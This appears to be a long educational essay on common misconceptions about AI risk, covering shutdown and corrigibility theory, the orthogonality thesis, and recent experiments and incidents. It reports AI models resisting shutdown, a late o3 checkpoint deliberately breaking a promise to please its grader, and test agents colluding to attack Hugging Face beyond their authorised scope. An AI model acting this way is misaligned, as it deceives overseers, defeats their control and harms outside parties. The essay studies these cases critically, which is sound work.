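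The compensation can also lead to strange behaviour. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press would be 10, and with the compensation the agent would expect 10 either way. It would be arranging its own shutdown to avoid bad news. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that such results follow from ordinary expected-utility maximisation and need no special theory of AI.

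If designers penalize interference with shutdown, an agent with a reason to interfere would look for methods that the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. Perez cites a proof in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that no ordinary penalty is large enough to ensure that disobeying a shutdown command is always the worse choice. Designers would have to give the command absolute priority over every other goal. But an agent that had to preserve its ability to shut down above all else might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that ability.

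Even "shut down" needs a definition. It is unclear whether an agent halfway through constructing a building should stop operating every crane at once or keep part of itself running for days to make the site safe.

Soares and colleagues also doubted that uncertainty would be enough. They imagined an agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but does not know what produces it. It might try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist when people try to stop it drugging them. The off-switch game avoids this outcome only because its robot also doubts whether it has the right measure of what people want. Nobody has shown how to ensure that a trained model has this kind of doubt.

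*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If such a system became able to escape human control, it would press its own shutdown button. The main worry, raised by Soares and colleagues, is that a system that cannot reach the button might do harm to make people press it.

### Thornley's theorems and a reply

Thornley proved three theorems about a much wider class of agents to find out how general the difficulty is. The first shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed.

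The second suggests that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer. Its run can be short or long, and it can find between zero and five facts in either, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Suppose the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long run. It must then prefer three facts in a long run to three in a short one, so it is not neutral about the button in that case. Thornley shows that the agent can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to prevent or cause the button press.

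The third theorem shows that a patient agent, one that gives up something now for a larger benefit later, will in some cases also give up something now to influence the button later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. Designers want agents that are patient and can tell better outcomes from worse ones, but these qualities also give an agent reasons to care about its button.

These theorems show which conditions a safe agent would have to violate, not that any particular AI will resist shutdown. Thornley uses them to search for a design that violates those conditions. He favours agents that have preferences between runs of the same length but none between a short run and a long one. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such an agent would choose at random between a short run and a long one, even if it could do far more good in the long one.

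Thorstad's main reply is that being asked to shut down could change what an agent prefers to do. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it, but it drops it if he tells it to. Similarly, a shutdown request is evidence that people have seen something dangerous, so a sensible AI would raise its estimate of disaster and might then prefer to be off. An agent that respects people's wishes would also care whether it obeyed or defied a request, whereas one of Thornley's conditions rules out caring about attempts to manipulate the button. Thorstad accepts that developers may fail to build agents that always do what people want, but he thinks such agents could still be very different from ones that would ignore an urgent warning and cause a catastrophe, just as his dog sometimes disobeys him without being a threat to his life.

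This is a good argument against the view that capable agents are bound to resist shutdown, but it depends on the agent caring about human wishes enough to outweigh its other goals. Thornley doubts that developers can currently be confident they have trained a strong and general aversion to manipulating the shutdown button, because they cannot predict or explain their models' behaviour well enough. Thorstad's conclusion is also limited to existential catastrophe. He gives no reason to think that a purchasing agent will always stop when its manager tells it to, and anyone who claims that agents can always be shut down needs such a reason too.

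### What the experiments found

Experiments reported in 2025 and 2026 found that some models resist shutdown under some conditions. In the best-known study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, several leading models often kept working on a set of problems after learning that they were about to be shut down. Telling the models to allow shutdown greatly reduced this behavior in some of them but had much less effect on one.

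Critics replied that the instructions were ambiguous because the models had also been given a task to finish. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same kind of test. They found that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main task, and that it stopped resisting when they made it clear that complying with shutdown came first. Thorstad adds that the original study used a single low-stakes task, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one of the thirteen models.

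The objection is a good reply to anyone who sees a survival instinct in these results, but it gives less support to the claim that people can always turn an AI off. Instrumental convergence requires only a task that shutdown would interrupt, not an instinct. People who write instructions in a hurry will sometimes leave the priorities unclear, so a switch that works only after careful wording is less dependable than it sounds.

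In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) removed one source of ambiguity by giving agents a way to check who had sent a shutdown request. They interrupted seven models during recorded software work. Most models complied nearly every time, but none complied in every case, and overall non-compliance ranged from 0.8% to 3.6% across three sets of tasks. Some carried on after confirming that a request was genuine, and gave unfinished work as their reason. Without the check, every model complied less often on at least one of the two sets of tasks where the researchers tested this.

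An agent can also be too willing to stop. In the same study, some models obeyed shutdown requests that the researchers had hidden in files, and the models that were best at obeying genuine requests tended to be the easiest to fool. Perez mentions an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. Developers therefore have to make agents stop when the right people ask, but not when anyone else does.

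Most of these tests use artificial situations, which models may recognize as tests. *ShutdownMod* measures only what an agent does after a request arrives. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would therefore get a perfect score if it persuaded its operator never to make one.

### What shutdown is good for

For most present systems, "turn it off" is good advice. When a language model is used to send an email, it only produces a request, and a separate program with access to the account sends the message. Perez explains that people can stop that program whatever the model writes, for example by revoking its password or cutting its connection. This is why Hugging Face could block an attack by agents it had not identified. Soares and colleagues, who take the long-term problem seriously, also accepted in 2015 that programmers could stop the systems of the time and correct them.

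Accepting shutdown is also a sound requirement for future models. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which applies to the company's in-house models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The draft bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

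The two rules work well together because people need to see what a model is doing to know when to stop it. But training may not produce a model that follows the rules, so Microsoft will still have to test whether its models resist being stopped. Rules about a model's conduct also can't determine who in a hospital may switch off its purchasing agent, or ensure that person is on duty.

Shutdown is not a complete solution, even when the switch works perfectly. Suppose a hospital manager turns off an AI purchasing agent that has been looking for ways around her spending limit, and it stops at once. The hospital is still bound by the contract the agent signed, and it still needs gloves. If she starts a new copy of the same model with the same instructions, it will probably look for ways around the limit too.

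## The belief that AI has no goals and will do what we mean

Many students would doubt that a restarted purchasing agent could look for loopholes. Students who discussed AI risk in class at an American public university in 2026 mostly agreed that AI has no desires and that a very capable AI would understand what its owner meant. Each belief rests on an argument that starts from a true premise but later makes a mistake.

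### An AI that only responds to prompts

The students' argument about desires has three premises:

1. An AI does something only when somebody gives it a prompt.
2. Anything that only responds to prompts wants nothing.
3. Anything that wants nothing cannot disobey, scheme or resist being stopped.

If all three are true, no AI can do any of those things. The students held this view firmly. They thought that even a bacterium has initiative, which a far more intelligent AI lacks and cannot gain through training.

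The word "want" causes confusion because it can refer to a feeling or to a pattern of behaviour. A thirsty person feels a desire for water. A chess program almost certainly feels nothing about winning, but it keeps playing towards checkmate. If its opponent blocks one attack, it starts another, and it can beat a beginner in a hundred different ways. The best way to predict how those games will end is to assume that the program is trying to win.

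A chess program is also entirely reactive, since it moves only after its opponent does. If wanting is a feeling, the program wants nothing but still resists every attempt to beat it, so the third premise is false. If wanting means steering toward an outcome, the program wants to win even though it only responds, so the second premise is false. The argument seems to work only because it uses "want" in both senses.

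The first premise is true of a chatbot, but it means less for an agent. Suppose someone at a company types one sentence asking an agent to get a broken program working overnight, then goes home. The software around the model feeds the model's output and the results of its actions back to it as the next input, perhaps thousands of times. Every step is a response, but after the first one the agent is mostly responding to the consequences of its own actions. If a repair fails, it tries another, and if it lacks a file, it looks for one. Companies can also set an agent to start whenever an email arrives, so nobody has to type a prompt.

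The students considered an AI with an open-ended task, such as making the world a better place. They expected it to work for a while, check in with its owner and stop when told. That is often a good prediction, and most models in shutdown tests complied nearly every time. But the prediction depends on how developers have trained these systems and doesn't follow from the fact that they wait for a prompt.

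The students are closer to the theorists than they may realise on whether machines have human passions. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) warns against attributing such passions to machines, as people do when they complain that the car didn't want to start. An artificial mind need not care at all about food, injury or reputation. He is wary even of calling self-preservation a "drive", because the word suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. People file tax returns to avoid the consequences of not filing, and nobody would call that a drive. An agent could avoid being switched off for the same sort of reason, without needing to feel anything about it.

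### Whether "goal" is the right word

Some researchers accept that AI systems steer towards outcomes but object to saying that they have goals. Much of this dispute concerns what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The stance works well for dogs, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why it works less well for language models. An animal's motives are easy to guess because it spends most of its life feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. An observer who knows what a dog wants can work out what it believes from where it goes. A language model's motives and beliefs are both uncertain, so the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. In a pure conversation, the model also does nothing except talk, so if it contradicts itself, there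 may be no further action to show which statement it believes.

*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that the stance actively misleads people, who instinctively assume that anything that can converse has a mind like their own. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a similar complaint about researchers who study scheming. In one example, researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance, and the researchers concluded that models can tell when they are being evaluated. That conclusion goes further than the result, because a model might recognise an evaluation in someone else's transcript without noticing when it is being evaluated itself.

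*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the fullest recent defence of the students' conclusion. A living thing dies unless it keeps feeding and repairing itself, so natural selection has given it an urge to survive, along with likes and dislikes that help it do so. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. A language model has no such history, and it produces text for people and takes its goals from their prompts. On this account, it therefore has no motive of its own to preserve itself or to dominate anyone.

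Heylighen may well be right about feelings, and his account explains why a bacterium seems to have something that ChatGPT lacks. But a goal that comes from a prompt is enough to cause trouble. The hospital told its purchasing agent to buy cheaply, which gave the agent a reason to split the glove order into five. Heylighen also accepts that reward hacking is a real problem. Prompts are probably not the only source of a model's goals, since training can leave tendencies that no prompt mentions.

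Whether the word "goal" fits AI systems is contested, and a student who avoids it has made no error. For control, it matters more what a system does when someone blocks the outcome it has been heading toward. If the system reliably finds a way around the obstacle, its owner has a problem, whether or not she calls that outcome a goal.

### The paperclip parable

The students' other argument was about a story that many of them found interesting but unconvincing. In the version they discussed, someone asks a very intelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it ends up extracting the iron from people's blood. Their objection can be set out like this:

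1. A very intelligent machine would understand what people meant by a request.
2. A machine that understands what people meant will do what they meant.
3. Nobody who asks for paperclips means that the machine should kill people for their iron.

It follows that the machine would leave people alone. The first premise looks much more plausible now than when the story was new. Earlier writers on AI worried, with good reason, that nobody could write down everything people care about. Heylighen shows how hard this is with an ordinary purchase. A shopper may consider price, safety, looks, reliability, bulk and whether she wants to support the shop, but she could not say whether sustainability matters to her three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. Tales like that of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat, are about wishes that leave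 out things the wisher cares about.

Language models have learned much of this from human writing, without anyone having to list it. A model asked for a cheap way to get paperclips will suggest a wholesaler. When the paperclip parable is still told as a warning about literal-minded machines, it describes a mistake that current models seldom make in ordinary use, and students are right to notice this.

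The original parable, however, was not about a misunderstanding. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a well-meaning team of programmers who make a serious mistake in designing a machine's goal system, so that its top goal really is to make paperclips. The machine knows what they had hoped for, but its goal is something else. In the same paper, he suggested that people could ask a superintelligence to help them work out "the real intention of our request". He thus granted the students' first premise more than twenty years ago. Understanding people was, for him, one more skill that a machine could use in the service of whatever goal it had. (In Universal Paperclips, too, the player knows perfectly well that her supervisors would object to the hypnotic drones.)

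The weak point is the second premise, which treats knowing what someone wants as a reason to do it. A tax adviser who designs a scheme to avoid a new tax has to know what the legislature meant, because her job is to find where the law's wording falls short of its intention. Similarly, the purchasing agent could not have kept each order just under $10,000 so neatly without understanding what the limit was for. Better understanding makes an aligned system more useful, but it also makes a misaligned one better at getting around rules.

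### The orthogonality thesis and its critics

The students' second premise may rest on a broader belief. Their instructor thinks many of them assume that objective standards of right and wrong exist, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover and follow them. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not guarantee this.

Bostrom's 2012 version of the thesis concerns final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a machine any particular goal, including a humane one.

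Bostrom draws some support for the orthogonality thesis from David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact about human wishes and still have no reason to fulfil them. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. *General Purpose Intelligence*, by Stuart Armstrong, who proposed utility indifference, defends a narrower form of the thesis. It argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, first as impractical theoretical models and then as physically possible machines.

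Vincent Müller, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the ethics of AI, and his co-author Cannon think that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people predict that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean something better than humans at nearly everything, but when they claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean only skill at finding ways to achieve a goal. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine better than humans at nearly everything would also be better at ethics, so it should be able to see that making paperclips does not justify killing people. They give the example of a superintelligence that plays Go. People who believe in the risk expect it to work out that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and Müller and Cannon ask why it would never also work out that keeping a promise is better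 than breaking one.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider the thought. But if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the thought is false, and a more intelligent machine is less likely to believe it. If "better" means "in keeping with the Ten Commandments", the machine may agree that keeping promises is better and still carry on as before, because the commandments are not part of its goal.

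The same reasoning suggests that the machine would be slow to change its goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser compares its goal with that of protecting ecosystems. It can judge the two only by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it should nearly always keep its current goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow view. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what his critics doubt.

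Häggström points out that the students' hope that morality would restrain a superintelligence depends on three claims: moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinion, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and whoever knows them is compelled to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three, and even if all three were true, they might not protect anyone. If the moral truth were that the universe should contain as much pleasure as possible, a machine that obeyed it might replace human beings with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom adds that a machine could be a superb planner and still lack whatever faculty people need to grasp moral facts.

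Critics have a counterexample to the strongest version of the orthogonality thesis. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a strong form, in which nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak form, in which each pair is possible in some environment. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy it and every paperclip in reach unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it agrees, the captor will maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser calculates that agreeing will lead to more paperclips, so it changes its goal. High intelligence and a love of paperclips don't last together in that environment, which makes the strong form false but doesn't refute the weak form.

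Heylighen bases a different objection on how developers build these systems. Language models learn values from the same human text that gives them their knowledge. He thinks the two have to be learned together, because any real situation offers an astronomical number of things to consider, and a machine with no human sense of what matters would never finish working out which were relevant. Philosophers call this the frame problem. On this view, a machine that had only a formula for counting paperclips could not become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

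This is a persuasive account of how today's models got their common sense. It is weaker as a reassurance, because a model that learns values along with knowledge may later lose the values and keep the knowledge. In the emergent misalignment experiments, further training on insecure code made GPT-4o give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, despite all the human writing it had already learned from. A model can also have a good sense of what is relevant without being committed to what is good, as a swindler does.

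By the strict test, a student who expects a superintelligence to be good holds a contested view that no experiment can settle yet. Researchers can, however, test the belief that today's systems will do what people mean because they understand it.

### Sides with the grader

Developers train models on tasks that an automatic grader scores. If the grader rewards what users want, a model that tries to serve users and one that tries to please the grader might behave identically. Apollo Research and OpenAI designed a test that separates the two by changing what models believe users and the grader want, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

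Højmark and colleagues began with trivial matters of programming style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. They had an AI write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, staff memos and style guides, in which the grader preferred one style and users preferred the other. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks without mentioning the preferences. If the first copy tends to use single quotation marks and the second double, each matching its grader's preference, then the grader has more influence on the model than users do. They put the preferences in training documents rather than in a prompt because a model might treat statements in a prompt as false, or might detect a test and give the answer the testers seemed to want.

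The comparison included two other authorities: OpenAI's leadership, representing the developer, and European law, which the researchers expected to matter little. The four authorities form six pairs, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each combination of pair, style feature and direction. With three style features and two directions, this made 36 copies for each version of the model. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one long run of reinforcement learning, and tested the copies on 14 sets of tasks.

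Averaged over those tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether it was paired with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Preferences changed comparatively little in the three pairs without the grader. If later versions had simply been better at absorbing documents, those pairs should have shifted as well. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming exercises but smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of tasks.

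Another experiment tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then found that it could complete its task only by using it. The documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and leaders who insisted on honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
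|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Learning that the grader cared about finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late one. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

These results bear on the claim that a system will do what people want if it understands what they want. In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership counted any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its unit tests had to pass, described what it was about to do as "explicit deception", and did it. Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way, but the 87% figure doesn't depend on it. The results also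 challenge Heylighen's view, because no prompt told the model to please a grader.

The researchers checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They also tried it on two models that another group's training had taught to cheat on programming tests. In a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

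The o3 results come from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. None of the four versions had gone through safety training, so the 87% figure does not describe the o3 that the public used. The measure also can't show whether a model treats the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else, or whether it feels anything about that approval. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader valued honesty. This could reassure a developer somewhat, provided the grader always rewards what people want and the model never concludes that nobody is grading.

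### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was not part of any planned experiment. The summer students had heard that the model responsible was trying to get the answers to its hacking test. They replied that OpenAI had told a model to hack and it had done so.

This reading has some merit. OpenAI had switched off some of the filters that normally block such behaviour, because they would have spoiled the test. The agents' job was to break into software, so the company was arguably mostly to blame for their aggressive behaviour. The students also knew of no serious damage, and they compared the case with reports of chatbots contributing to suicides. Their instructor suspects that they would have judged a model more harshly if it had hacked a system to get the answers to a physics exam.

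METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, gives the fullest account of what the agents did in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that the instructions were narrower than the students supposed. Each agent was told to break into one target program using one specified flaw, and warned that any other method would count as a failure.

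For many agents this was impossible, though nobody had intended it to be. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. These agents began to look for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for other agents, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the secret code that would prove success on any of the tasks. They did not simply submit it, because they expected the scoring system to check their records and reject a code obtained in the wrong way.

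They were mistaken, because OpenAI's scoring system made no such check and they could have received full marks by submitting the code. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scoring worked. METR had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and 97 showed interest in the scoring system. It was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The story the students heard, that the model was after the answers, is therefore true of only some of the agents.

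The agents' own reasoning is the strongest evidence that they were not following OpenAI's instructions. One noted that "The user only authorizes target server" and not Hugging Face's systems. Another wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Of the agents that had been active on the message board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. A locksmith hired to test one door would not be following instructions if he broke into a neighbour's office to find out how the client marks such tests.

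A few agents recognised limits and held back. One called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Another kept using its stolen access but refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. When one agent asked whether it could email a researcher to request data, a second vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first complied. But METR found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

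If alignment means doing what designers or users intend, this behavior was misaligned, and the students' reading conflicts with the record. The case also counts against both of their arguments. Some agents ran for days without a new message from any person, and when one route failed they tried others. They were still responding to prompts, but the prompts came from other agents. They also understood the restriction well enough to describe it accurately while breaking it.

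It is less clear why they behaved this way. Their preoccupation with scoring resembles what Højmark and colleagues measured in o3, but METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. Wanting a high score doesn't explain everything, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for other agents. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in certain cases. Some agents may therefore have treated their peers' requests as legitimate instructions. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

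METR's evidence has limits too. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though METR considers none of the unmarked removals important. The records were so long that AI agents had to do most of the reading, and they made mistakes. The model that did this work, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

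The students had a stronger argument when they objected that talk of "rogue AI" helps companies avoid blame. OpenAI chose to run the test with tens of thousands of agents at once. It had found agents misusing the same shared system a few days earlier, and it restarted the experiments after trying to fix the problem. People can hold the company responsible for these decisions and still accept that the agents went beyond their task.

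## Overstating the danger, or what alignment would solve

A student who has just learned how hundreds of agents broke out of a hacking test may conclude that people are bound to lose control of AI. Courses and advocates can encourage this mistake by presenting the argument for loss of control without the conditions it depends on. They can also leave students thinking that solving alignment would remove all of the danger.

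### The conditions in the argument

Even very pessimistic writers seldom call catastrophe inevitable. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to stop. The institute expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, but thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it.

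A forecast of catastrophe is a contested view. The misconception is that instrumental convergence proves the forecast. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out how much more the argument needs, in six premises about the years up to 2070 that Thorstad restates:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
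4. Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Someone who gave each of the six premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would give the conclusion about a 26% chance. Other routes to catastrophe would add to that figure, and the first two premises seem more likely now than when Carlsmith published them in 2021. But a person could be certain of the conclusion on these grounds only if they were certain of all six premises.

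Instrumental convergence is supposed to support the third and fourth premises. Thorstad objects that people move from the claim that power is useful to the claim that agents will pursue it, and then to the claim that they will pursue it on a catastrophic scale. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he likes being paid, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Misalignment also comes in degrees. An agent that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but probably harmless.

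Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem in 2021 that seems to make resistance to shutdown the normal case. In a simplified version, a patient agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state for good, or enter a room where it can settle in any of three other states. Of the 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, 18 put the highest reward in the room, so in that sense most reward functions favour staying on.

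Thorstad objects that this is a count of possible agents. An agent whose highest reward lies in shutdown will shut down, however many rearrangements of its rewards would have favoured the room. He also shows that a designer could easily reverse the count by replacing the shutdown state with nine harmless ones, in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. Nine out of twelve arrangements would then put the highest reward in one of the sheep-counting states. A defender of the alarming conclusion could reply that a sensible agent would treat the nine states as one, but then the number of states is no longer much help in predicting what the agent will do.

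*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds more truth in the idea. It treats an agent's unknown goals as if they were picked at random from all possible goals. Even if agents generally tend to pursue power, the theory then can't always rank two options by how much power they give. Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent could have either a bigger budget or access to the payroll system. Which gives it more power depends on what it wants to do. The theory predicts more when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal, so its limits are least reassuring in the case that worries people most. Even then, the argument for catastrophe needs further premises, including that developers can't be confident they have trained the tendency out before they deploy the agent.

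### Harm without hatred

In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) tried to calm readers of the technology news site VentureBeat, but the picture above his article shows a robot staring at knives. Pictures like this suggest that the danger comes from a machine that has become conscious and resents people.

The arguments that AI could be dangerous don't depend on a machine that hates people, just as a chess program doesn't need feelings to win. Stuart Russell imagines an AI that hates nobody and has a good goal, to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it gives every living person tumours so that it can test its drugs.

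An AI system can escape control whether or not it is conscious. A student who thinks the danger depends on consciousness may panic when a chatbot describes its feelings, or relax when a philosopher persuades her that it has none. Whether AI systems are conscious does matter for how people should treat them.

Thorstad thinks language models understand morality too well to behave like that. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone to speed up its research, and it refused, citing the harm. That refusal is weak evidence of how an agent would act. The month after his paper appeared, agents at OpenAI accurately described the limits of their task while breaking them. But they did nothing like giving people cancer, so the incident doesn't make Russell's story likely either.

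### Rare incidents and usual behaviour

Students can also mistake a striking laboratory result for a description of the chatbot on their phones. Many of these experiments test whether a behaviour can occur at all. The emergent misalignment results, for example, came from models that researchers had deliberately trained on bad answers.

Estimating how often AI incidents happen requires counting them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. They also ran without the cyber safeguards that come with released models. Anthropic later scanned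 about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

Four cases in 481 million is one in 120 million. Anthropic had found three of the four in an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. Those transcripts all came from cyber tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The larger set also came mostly from testing and training, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary conversations. The first search missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident, and the larger one relied on Claude to review Claude's behaviour, so there may be cases that neither caught.

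Good behaviour in most cases doesn't prove that a model is safe. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about future ones. Franzen reports that in September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

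RohanS (2026) suggests in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* that models that do what people intend on the vast majority of inputs might still pose an existential risk of over 10% because of what they do on the rest. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed in the same discussion, and expects most of the risk to come from AIs that consistently have large-scale unintended goals. They disagree about forecasts, and neither has made an error that a teacher could correct.

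### A finding of low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, as of July 2026, as low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, checked this rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with it as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

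They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Because of examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

People who say there is nothing to worry about need a reason for safety that will still hold when models become more capable, so they can't rely on the limits of current models. Reviewers who distrusted much of Anthropic's case still judged the current risk to be low, and anyone certain of doom has to explain why. A pessimist could consistently accept that rating for the July models and expect much worse from later ones, but would need an argument about those later models.

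METR's other reviews show how quickly such a rating can go out of date. Earlier in the year, METR judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

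For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

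Teachers should be even more careful with percentages from opinion surveys. Newspapers widely reported the 5% median estimate, from the survey by Grace and colleagues, of the chance of human extinction or something as bad. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, who declined to take part and doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether researchers are concerned. The survey is reasonable evidence of their concern, but a teacher who presents the 5% as a measured risk overstates what it shows.

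### A faithful agent and a bad governor

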